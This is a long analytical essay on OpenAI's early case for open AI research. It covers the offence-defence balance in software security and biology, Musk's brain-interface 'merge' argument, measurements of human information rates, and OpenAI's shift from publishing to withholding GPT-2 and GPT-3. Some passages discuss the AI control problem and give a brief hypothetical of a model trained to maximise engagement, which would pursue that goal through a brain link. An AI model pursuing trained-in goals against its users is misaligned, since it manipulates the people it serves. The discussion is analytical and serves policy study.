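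With invented numbers (r = 0.1, five years and five ideas), the lone researcher succeeds less than 1% of the time, whereas a group of ten succeeds about 97% of the time. If others have already published four of the ideas, the lone researcher has only one left to find, and the chance of success rises to 39%. Openness therefore reduces the big laboratory's advantage, as the founders wanted. But if the last idea sets off a fast takeoff, whoever finds it first takes everything, and that could be anybody. Bostrom noted that openness would then make it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. Openness would make this less likely if hardware were the bottleneck, since a small group is unlikely to own most of the world's computers.

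Another difficulty is that defence may cost far more than attack. Bostrom imagined a future in which a microbe that devastates the natural environment is cheap to engineer and far too expensive to protect against. Someone would eventually release it, by accident, for blackmail or in a war, and the more people who could make it, the sooner that would happen. If each of n independent holders has a probability p of releasing the microbe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.01%, that chance is 0.1% with ten holders and 63% with ten thousand. The balance argument assumes that extra holders add to the defence as well as to the attack, but here they add only to the danger, because no one can undo the first release.

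Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outsiders can find safety problems that a laboratory's own staff would rather not see, and developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to rush. He also thought that openness made it less likely that a few people would keep all the gains of AI for themselves, which was the founders' central concern. But he pointed out that if a laboratory plans to be open now and to close up when AI becomes dangerous, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the AI that matters. Sutskever's email of January 2016 shows that the founders privately had such a plan.

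### Attack and defence in software

Computer security is the best test of whether defence is much harder than attack, because both sides already use similar AI on the same programs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 90% chance that the attacker's flaw is one the defender missed. If each side finds five, the attacker almost certainly has at least one that still works. If both find all ten and the defender fixes them, the attacker has no flaws left to use.

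AI could in principle bring everyone to that last stage, but it has so far been better at finding flaws than at fixing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. An attacker with the same system could have used the flaws it found but didn't repair. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, introduces research with gloomier results on repairs, as the title indicates. The number of known flaws is also rising fast. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, passed on a social media post that put the previous month's discoveries at 3% of all the critical software flaws ever found. The figure is rough and doesn't distinguish flaws that defenders found from those that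 attackers found. Whoever finds a flaw, the discovery makes people safer only once somebody has made and installed the repair.

Defenders have less and less time to act. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents can turn publicly available clues about a flaw into a working attack. Programmers have traditionally kept a flaw quiet while they prepared the repair, but this now protects users less well. By October 2025, defenders already had only days to deal with some flaws after disclosure. Yet Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many companies with neglected security have escaped so far because there were too few skilled criminals to attack them all, and AI removes that shortage.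 These companies belong in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, where few defenders act and each attack is costly to stop.

Some evidence also favours the defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in live contests where they had to break into an opponent's systems while protecting their own. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the systems also kept running, they found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. That is far from k = 100. But both sides in a contest work under the same rules, whereas a hospital has to keep old equipment running and a criminal can fail a thousand times with little consequence. Real attackers have one handicap, though, because they usually need several steps to finish an attack and may be detected at each one.

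Defenders have also begun to organise. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, describes industry coalitions that are trying to secure the freely shared software that much of the internet runs on. This supports the third premise, although the defenders cooperating here are companies rather than the millions of individuals Musk had in mind.

Whether capabilities are "about the same" depends on the measure. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models on a simulated attack. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. So a moderate lag in average progress can mean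 a several-fold difference in completed attacks. The testers used a single benchmark and switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

Alexander finds this gap reassuring. He argues that if the closed models are under control, their developers will have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before anyone can download something as strong. He expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even after that. His argument is quite different from the founders', because the protection comes from a few companies having stronger AI than everyone else, and it depends on those companies using their lead for defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers can run open-weight models offline, where no one can watch them, while a lack of quality standards for AI security tools holds defenders back.

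### Biology, where one attack may be enough

In biology the balance argument is much weaker, because a defender's AI can't recall a virus once it has been released. At present, the main obstacle for attackers is the practical difficulty of making a weapon, which takes equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill. AI mainly helps with the skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Studies disagree on whether such help would bring a novice closer to making a weapon. Earlier ones found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Most of this research used few participants, and the models it tested soon became outdated.

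Specialised tools for biological design are already widely distributed. The same report cites a study that judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and was available to anyone. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Researchers also use these tools to develop vaccines and drugs, so restricting them would slow that work.

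Alexander is less alarmed than these figures might suggest. He notes in Astral Codex Ten that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments is zero. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack will probably be small, and governments will then panic and ban the models. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a small attack might never come as a warning. A ban also wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

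The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defences that include checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, reducing infection indoors and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. AI can help with much of this, particularly with detecting pathogens and designing vaccines. But laboratories, DNA suppliers and health authorities are the ones that would have to use it, and they could do so whether or not everyone else had an equally capable AI.

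## Why Musk thought distribution also needed a link to the brain

The balance argument works only if each AI obeys its holder, and OpenAI's founders did not explain in 2015 how they would achieve that. Musk's own answer was that if a fast enough connection turned a person and an AI into one being, the AI would have no separate will with which to disobey. He called such a link a further advantage in December 2015, and by September 2016 he was calling it a requirement.

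### Musk's argument in 2016 and 2017

On 1 June 2016 Musk spoke at the Code Conference, a meeting of technology executives in California. According to Ricker's *Elon Musk*, he said that AI would leave people behind "by a lot" and that even in the benign case they would be "like a house cat". Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)* notes that no official transcript exists, so his words come from press reports.

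Musk proposed adding a layer to the brain. The limbic system deals with instinct and emotion, the cortex does the thinking, and an AI would form "a third layer, above the cortex", in Digital Trends' wording. It would connect through a high-bandwidth brain-computer interface, one that could carry a lot of information per second. Musk called this device a neural lace, a name from the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots* quotes him as saying that somebody had to build one, and that he probably should if nobody else did.

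The whole argument appears in an interview that Y Combinator put out on 15 September 2016, Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. (Altman calls OpenAI six months old in it, so they probably recorded it that summer.) It has five steps:

1. No company or small group should control advanced AI. Even a well-meaning owner is a danger, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it.
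2. People already have a digital self, which consists of their email, phones, computers and applications, and it makes them "effectively superhuman".
3. The connection between the cortex and this digital self is extremely slow.
4. A fast connection would merge the two, and the person would become an "AI human symbiote".
5. If anyone who wants this can have it, nobody needs to fear an AI dictator, "because we are the AI, collectively".

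Musk said that he, Altman and the others had created OpenAI to take the first step, spreading AI, but he added that this "needs to be combined with solving the high bandwidth interface to the cortex". So by his account, OpenAI could do everything it had promised in its announcement and still not make people safe.

Musk introduced all this as "not prescriptive" but "hopefully predictive", and as the best available alternative he could think of. But he also acted on it, founding the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, according to *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of its first patient. The disclaimer therefore makes more sense as a sign of reluctance. In 2015 Musk had told Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. Merging with it was his fallback once he had decided that nobody could stop it from being built.

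In January 2017 Musk repeated the argument on a panel at Asilomar in California, where Bostrom and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also spoke. According to Big Think, he said a good future required the "democratization of AI" and a solution to the bandwidth constraint. With both, AI would be tied to "the sum of individual human will", according to another Big Think report. This is close to "the sum of humanity", a phrase Altman had cut from Musk's draft of the founding sentence. Musk seems to have thought the brain link would connect each person's will to the will of all.

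Fortune (2017) reported that the next month, in Dubai, he said that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", particularly output from the brain. In the interview with Altman he had said that widespread merging would solve the control problem, but in Dubai he said only that the interface "maybe solves" it, according to *Cyborg Future*.

In April 2017, Musk explained in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* why speed mattered so much to him. If people communicate too slowly, he told Urban, the AI is "just going to go by itself". He argued that the more separate an AI is from people, the more likely it is to turn on them. With a fast enough link, the AI would feel like part of the person, as the cortex and the limbic system do now. In Urban's example, someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" without attributing the hunger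 to the limbic system.

Musk also restated the case for spreading AI. He argued that nobody has to worry if everyone comes from Superman's home planet, but that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster. He imagined billions of symbiotes who would "collectively, make decisions about the future". For the first time, he stressed that superintelligence must not arrive too long before the interface does.

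### How fast people can express themselves

Musk's third step rests on the idea that people think faster than they can type with their thumbs. Researchers can test this by measuring how much information people express, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from nearly a century of research and put the overall rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They start with an advanced typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The sum is therefore

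2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Other activities give similar figures, although some are several times higher:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
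| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The Rubik's cube is the most damaging example for Musk's argument. A competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while hardly moving. If slow hands were the main limit on people, looking should have been much faster than solving, but the two took about the same time.

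Zheng and Meister call the belief in a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like being able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he used, so he "could just use a telephone" instead.

Musk gave Urban a good example for the other side. He said he could picture a bouquet of flowers very clearly but would need a lot of words to describe it even approximately. Zheng and Meister discuss how people seem to see more of a real scene than they do, though they don't discuss imagined flowers. A room looks sharp and colourful all over, although people see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Dinner guests who close their eyes struggle to describe the scene in front of them. Musk's bouquet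 may likewise seem clearer to him than it is, and he might not be able to say how many stems it has.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious ones, such as walking, might run at much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). This distinction matters for designing an artificial leg but less for Musk's argument, because he wanted people to tell an AI what they want, which they do consciously.

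Matt Angle replies at greater length in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He works at Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has a commercial reason to defend fast interfaces. He points out that an implant may have to record a lot of data to recover a short message, just as a speed camera must take a sharp photograph to capture the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that making decisions is only part of experience. In a fairground game he invents, a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information, but having a robot throw the ball on command would take away all the fun.

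These are good reasons to build better implants for people who are paralysed or blind. But Angle says the figures undercut stories in which an interface lets the mind transcend the body, and he does not claim that people have a fast stream of unexpressed intentions. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, is slightly more open to Musk's view, because all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a faster inner stream might exist. Its size is still an open question.

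The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. The estimate for speech is about 13, assuming a slow narrator and 1 bit per character, but 39 in the study of 17 languages. These differences are far too small to close the gap Musk described between people and computers. In Dubai he said that a computer can send a trillion bits per second. Even if an implant made a person a thousand times faster, from 10 bits per second to 10,000, the computer would still be 100 million times faster.

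Urban raised this objection himself. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. That is a fair defence of research on interfaces, but it doesn't show that interfaces would make a person and a superintelligence one being, which the fourth step requires.

### What Neuralink's implants can do

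Neuralink's implant picks up signals from the parts of the brain that control movement, and software turns them into commands. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), an overview in Chinese, traces the implant's progress. In early 2024, the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, showed he could move a cursor, browse the web and play games by thought. On 23 July 2026, the company released a video of a trial participant driving an electric wheelchair and adjusting its seat by thought. A separate study is testing control of a robotic arm. In late January 2026, Neuralink said 21 people had enrolled in its trials worldwide, and in August the implant was still in clinical trials.

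*Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reported on 4 October that Neuralink's latest published speed for moving a cursor is 11.32 bits per second. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) reports that Neuralink trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which made calibration several times faster. According to that report's headline, the cursor is now faster than healthy people's.

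Suppose a screen shows a grid of 900 squares and the user has to click one. Picking the right square carries just under 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second means slightly more than one correct click a second. Whether that is faster than using a healthy hand depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse, and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a headset that needs no surgery. But researchers convert clicks into bits in more than one way, so these figures may not be comparable with Neuralink's.

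For someone who can't move their hands, 11.32 bits per second is an excellent result. Earlier implants were much slower. Zheng and Meister cite one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, about half the speed of their typist. The record is less encouraging for Musk's argument, because it is close to the rate that Zheng and Meister predicted for him. A cursor test can't settle the matter, since it measures only choices among squares. But Neuralink has so far restored roughly the speed of a healthy person's hand, and Musk needs it to be thousands of times faster.

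Musk is also late in meeting his own condition about timing. In 2017 he expected people without disabilities to be able to use such a device in 8 to 10 years, so between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and how well the trials went. The writer Ramez Naam told Urban that it might take 50 years before people got implants for reasons other than disability. MIT Technology Review reported that Musk accepted Neuralink would have to find a disease to treat first. That requires medical trials, which are slow for good reason, and AI developers don't have to wait for them.

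### Speed is not control

If Neuralink solved all of this and built a link with very high bandwidth, a person and an AI could communicate faster, but it is not obvious that the person would be in charge.

A hostage can talk to a kidnapper at full speed and still have no control over what the kidnapper does. A ship's captain controls a huge vessel with a few words a minute because the crew are trained and willing to carry out orders. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about robots for paralysed people. If the robot predicts what its user is likely to want, "Siri: sip beer" is a sufficient command. In each case, control depends on whether the one receiving the order is disposed to obey it.

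More bandwidth helps a person supervise an AI. At 10 bits per second, a person could answer at most ten yes-or-no questions a second. If an AI made a thousand decisions a second, its owner could check 1% of them. An interface ten times faster would raise that to 10%, but the owner would still have to trust the AI with the other 90%. The owner would also have to understand each question, and nobody can do that for ten hard questions a second.

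Jiang also points out that an implant with more electrodes can detect more of what is going on in a brain, including half-formed plans, passing emotions and words the person has considered but decided not to say. Such a signal becomes the person's own expression only when the person recognises and confirms it. A man who feels a flash of anger at his boss has not decided to resign, so an AI that sent a resignation letter for him would not be extending his will.

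So the designers of a merged AI would have to choose whether it acts on whatever it detects or waits for the person to confirm each choice. Acting immediately would be fast, but the AI would often do things the person had not chosen. If it waited, it could go no faster than the person can choose. Musk took the second option when Urban asked whether other people would be able to read his thoughts, saying, "If you don't will it, it doesn't happen." This sensibly protects privacy, but it brings back the slow human step that the interface was meant to remove.

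An AI could partly avoid the choice by learning which signals it may act on. It might learn that its user always wants the lights off at eleven, and stop asking. But a good assistant can learn that without an implant, and the harder the decision, the less anyone would want the AI to assume the answer.

### Who would run the third layer

Urban describes the digital layer as an implant connected to a "cloud-based customized AI system". The AI would run on a provider's servers, and the user would reach it through a connection inside the skull.

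Suppose the company that hosts the AI releases an update that makes it slightly favour a chain of shoe shops in return for payment. A user of an ordinary chatbot might notice that its advice had changed, but a merged user would start to like the chain's shoes and take this for a personal preference. Musk wanted the AI to feel like part of the person so that it would not be an outsider. But people are much better at suspecting outsiders than themselves, so the more complete the merger feels, the harder it becomes to notice someone else's influence.

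Urban saw this danger from criminals. He wrote that a hacker who could send information into a brain might change someone's vote without the victim ever knowing. He expected a large "brain security" industry to defend against such attacks. But the provider of the AI would not need to break in, because it would already have permission to send updates.

This arrangement also threatens Musk's first step. If three companies ran the digital layers of five billion people, only those companies would control advanced AI. A small group could therefore still hold the power after everybody had merged with AI, and people might find it harder to object.

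A user could avoid some of this by running an open-weight model at home, but would still depend on the implant's maker for repairs and for the software inside it. Zheng and Meister report that the major makers of sight-restoring implants have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* puts the number of people stuck with useless or failing devices in the hundreds.

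### Does merging solve the control problem or assume it solved?

In describing the danger to Urban, Musk asked how anyone could make sure that AIs' goals were not contrary to humanity's interests if the AIs were separate from people and vastly more intelligent. He answered that with a tight enough symbiosis, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'—it would be you".

But an AI's goals come from how its developers train it, and a faster connection doesn't change them. Suppose a developer accidentally trains an AI to maximise the time people spend talking to it. If someone connects that AI to their brain, it will still pursue that goal, now with a direct route to their moods. For the person to be safe, the AI would have to share the person's goals before being connected, and ensuring that it does is the control problem. Merging with an AI might be wonderful if its developers had already solved that problem,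 but then people would have much less need to merge for protection.

Musk's best reply is his comparison with the brain. He told Altman that the cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, yet the two work together well, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. Perhaps a superintelligent third layer could work with the cortex in the same way. The cortex even spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives, such as those for food and company, so a more intelligent layer need not turn against a simpler one.

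The comparison fails because an AI in a data centre would keep working if its human partner died, whereas a cortex can't survive without the rest of the body. Evolution also shaped the cortex and limbic system together over millions of years to keep the same animal alive. Even these two parts of the brain don't always agree, despite their excellent connection. Urban describes a limbic system that wants a ninth sweet in a row while the thinking part of the brain objects. He wrote that a disagreement between an AI and its human partner would feel like a similar internal debate, but he doesn't explain why the human side would win.

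A more modest version of Musk's idea, in which an AI learns from the brain's error signals, is easier to defend. Brains produce these signals when something has gone wrong, and Jiang lists them among the things a better implant could detect. An AI could use them to learn what its user dislikes much faster than by waiting for complaints. If it knocked over a cup, the user's error signal would immediately mark that as a mistake. This could help with everyday tasks, but it would fail where the control problem is most serious, because a person can't react with alarm to a plan that is too complicated to understand or to harm that hasn't happened yet.

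Even if merging worked for each person, making the device available to everyone would not be enough to make "we are the AI, collectively" true, because some people will not want electrodes in their brains. By Musk's reasoning, those who refused would be the house cats, living among far more intelligent neighbours.

The people who accepted the implant would not be equal either. At Asilomar, Musk expected "a relatively even playing field", more egalitarian than today's. But if two people had identical implants and one rented a thousand times as much compute, that person would be more powerful. Musk would still need a way to distribute compute evenly and a way for billions of symbiotes to settle their disagreements.

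### Altman's version of the merge

Altman came to share the goal. When Musk brought up the brain interface in 2016, Altman said, "Humans are so slow." In December 2017 he argued in a short blog essay, "The Merge", that a merger of people and machines was probably the best outcome available. He reasoned that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, so it would be better for them to be on one team. Otherwise humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

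His version didn't depend on bandwidth. He wrote that the merge could involve electrodes, but could also happen if everyone became very close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, and his evidence was that phones determine what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think.

This evidence fits badly with the founding sentence. A phone that tells its owner what to do does not extend the owner's will and, if anything, influences it. In Musk's account, merging puts people in control of AI, but Altman's examples suggest that people can become closely connected to a machine while it, or the company that runs it, gains more control over them.

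Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later co-founded Merge Labs to build the hardware. The company announced itself on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI said the same day that it was investing. Several investors contributed about $252 million in total, so the $250 million mentioned in many headlines was roughly the size of the whole funding round, not OpenAI's share. OpenAI reportedly invested the most, but it did not disclose the amount in its announcement.

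Merge Labs wants to connect to neurons with molecules instead of the electrodes Neuralink uses, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain without an implant in the tissue. If this works, it would remove one obstacle to Musk's fifth step, since many more people might accept an interface that didn't require electrodes in the brain. In early 2026, though, Merge Labs was a research programme with no product.

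In its announcement, OpenAI said that such interfaces would benefit from AI that could interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals, and that it would work with Merge Labs on AI models for the research. This is realistic as engineering, because brain signals are hard to read and a model can fill in the gaps. But the interface then depends on the AI's guess about what the user wants. If the guess is wrong, the user may find out only after the AI has acted. Whoever trains the model will also influence its guesses.

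## How OpenAI went from publishing its research to withholding it

OpenAI published most of its research for its first few years, but by 2023 it would not reveal the size of its best model. Before the laboratory opened, the founders had already planned to withhold some of its work, because they thought some technology would be too dangerous to share. Competition gave them another reason, which they rarely mentioned in public until 2023. The two reasons are hard to tell apart because withholding research keeps it from both criminals and rivals.

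### Limits the founders planned

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for the laboratory's board. The two of them and Sutskever would sit on it and elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces Musk's reply from the same day. He complained that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator and that the pay scheme muddied people's incentives, but he did not object to the rule.

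The rule would not have restricted most research. A researcher could have published a better translation program without asking, for example, because it does not endanger humanity. A board on which three of the five members were founders would have made the hard judgement of whether a given technology was dangerous. OpenAI's founding document was vaguer and left the company free to decide when to open source its technology. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, the company said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

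On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his co-founders Hassabis's warning about open-sourcing AI, which linked to Scott Alexander's essay. Sutskever replied within an hour that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He was thinking of a fast takeoff, in which "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" could easily build an unsafe AI if OpenAI shared everything. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, and possibly for some years, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

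The bad actor Sutskever describes would need an enormous number of computers. In 2016 that ruled out hobbyists and most criminals, and left governments and a few large companies, including the one OpenAI existed to oppose. In the email, Sutskever also treats openness as a way to attract researchers, who build their reputations on published work. The founders had given the public a different reason three weeks earlier, when Musk called spreading AI the best defence against misuse. Sutskever's reason would lapse once OpenAI could attract researchers in some other way. The email shows that Sutskever, who ran the research, saw openness as temporary. A single hurried email doesn't prove that the founders' public argument was insincere, though, and Musk went on making that argument for years.

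The exchange became awkward for Musk when he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, OpenAI's lawyer brought up Musk's "yup" in court and asked whether his own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. "No, but it will," Musk said.

Brockman prepared a milder version for the public in March 2016, when Wired's fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In his draft reply, which Musk approved, Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The only thing he promised "in all cases" was that OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". The word "immediately" suggests that he had in mind a delay during which people could prepare, rather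 than permanent secrecy.

### Rivals who were reading

None of these early plans mention competitors as a reason for secrecy, but the founders soon had cause to think about them. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to do parkour. DeepMind acknowledged this in its papers. OpenAI had set out to prevent a DeepMind victory, but publishing its research was saving DeepMind work.

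The next day Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. Anyone who takes that threat seriously has a reason to stop publishing, since published research can be obtained without any such effort.

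Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, made the commercial argument most clearly. In an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, he wrote that progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data, and that a company with more of both could copy any clever idea in a paper almost at once. If OpenAI could not compete seriously with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free". The founders had expected published research to strengthen the weaker players, but Karpathy expected it to help most the company that could run the ideas on the largest scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and told them that Karpathy was "exactly right".

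That same evening Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had few papers at a leading conference because "we don't encourage paper writing." In its 2015 announcement OpenAI had said that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish. Brockman may only have meant that he valued working systems above papers, since in the same email he wanted OpenAI to keep other laboratories "honest and open" by its example. Even so, within about two years, and for reasons other than the danger of anything it had built, OpenAI had dropped one of the few concrete commitments in its announcement.

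OpenAI gave the public a different reason in its Charter, released in April 2018. It said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Altman had sent a draft of the Charter on 2 April to Musk, who had recently left the board, and Musk replied that it "sounds fine".

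The Charter doesn't list competition among the reasons to publish less, although Karpathy's email had reached the founders two months earlier. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A laboratory that has to stay ahead will want to keep its best methods from its rivals even when the methods are harmless. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "security", which could cover some of this secrecy if it included keeping research from China.

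### GPT-2: a nine-month delay

OpenAI first applied the new policy ten months later, to a language model called GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion weights, over ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in coherent English, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

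On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and text-generation code. It feared that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit who could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

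The decision caused a row. Critics pointed out that Photoshop had long made it possible to fake pictures. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for news.

In May OpenAI settled on what it called a staged release. The February version had been 8% of the full model's size, MIT Technology Review reported, and the next was about a quarter. A half-size version came out in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile OpenAI gave the larger versions to selected partners who studied misuse, and published about 250,000 samples of each version's output so other researchers could work on detecting it.

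By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. Its partners had found that readers could think GPT-2's writing as credible as New York Times articles, and that it was very hard to detect. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had, within six months, rebuilt the full model it was keeping from the public. Some of them chose a staged release too, so OpenAI had influenced other groups' behaviour as well as delaying its own model.

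In *Our principles*, a statement of 26 April, Altman (2026) called the fear over GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He seems right about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit. A propagandist would still have needed people to read the output and discard the bad half, so the model would not have saved as much labour as OpenAI feared. But the absence of misuse in August 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public then had only the smaller versions. Altman's verdict also doesn't extend to stronger models. OpenAI had described GPT-2 as the "early beginnings" of concerns it expected to grow.

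Altman added that OpenAI had learned "iterative deployment" from the episode, meaning that it releases a system, sees how society copes with it, and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI could have halted the staged release of GPT-2, but it could not have recalled the weights it had already published. With hosted access, it can also tighten the rules after release. The lesson therefore favours hosted access, although Altman now thinks that withholding GPT-2's weights was unnecessary.

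Little evidence suggests that OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model for commercial reasons. It had no product to protect, and it published the model's size and design on the first day, which allowed five groups to copy it. A company guarding a trade secret would not have published those details or released the full model nine months later.

### GPT-3: access without the weights

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. In May 2020 it published a paper describing the design and training data of the model, which had 175 billion weights. The following month it began to offer access through an application programming interface, or API, which let a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back. At first people had to apply and wait for approval.

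OpenAI gave three reasons for this when it opened the service. Selling access would help pay for its research. The model was so large that few organisations besides big companies could have run it. OpenAI could respond if people misused the API, which it could not do with a downloaded copy.

The point about size is sound. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 needs 3 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-3 needs 350, far more than an ordinary computer had. A small business could have done almost nothing with a downloaded copy of GPT-3, but it could pay OpenAI a few cents to use the model. In 2020, hosted access probably let more people use GPT-3 than releasing the weights would have. But it gave them less power than having their own copy would, because OpenAI could read what they sent, change the price or cut them off.

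Safety was also a real reason, but it can't explain the rights OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces a filing in which Musk's lawyers describe the March 2021 deal. The deal gave Microsoft the right to commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI, and to place up to ten employees at OpenAI. The lawyers were arguing Musk's case, but these terms are specific enough to check. Microsoft had paid for rights that no university or rival could get, however careful it was. OpenAI made the deal because it needed capital, and it had listed money first among its reasons for offering the API.

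Five groups had copied GPT-2 in about six months, but it took about two years before anyone could download a model as large as GPT-3. Meta offered the weights of one to researchers in May 2022, and an international group of volunteers and academics released another to everybody that July. As training became more expensive, secrets began to last for years instead of months, which made them more valuable to a company whether its motive was caution or greed.

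### The open model OpenAI nearly released in 2022

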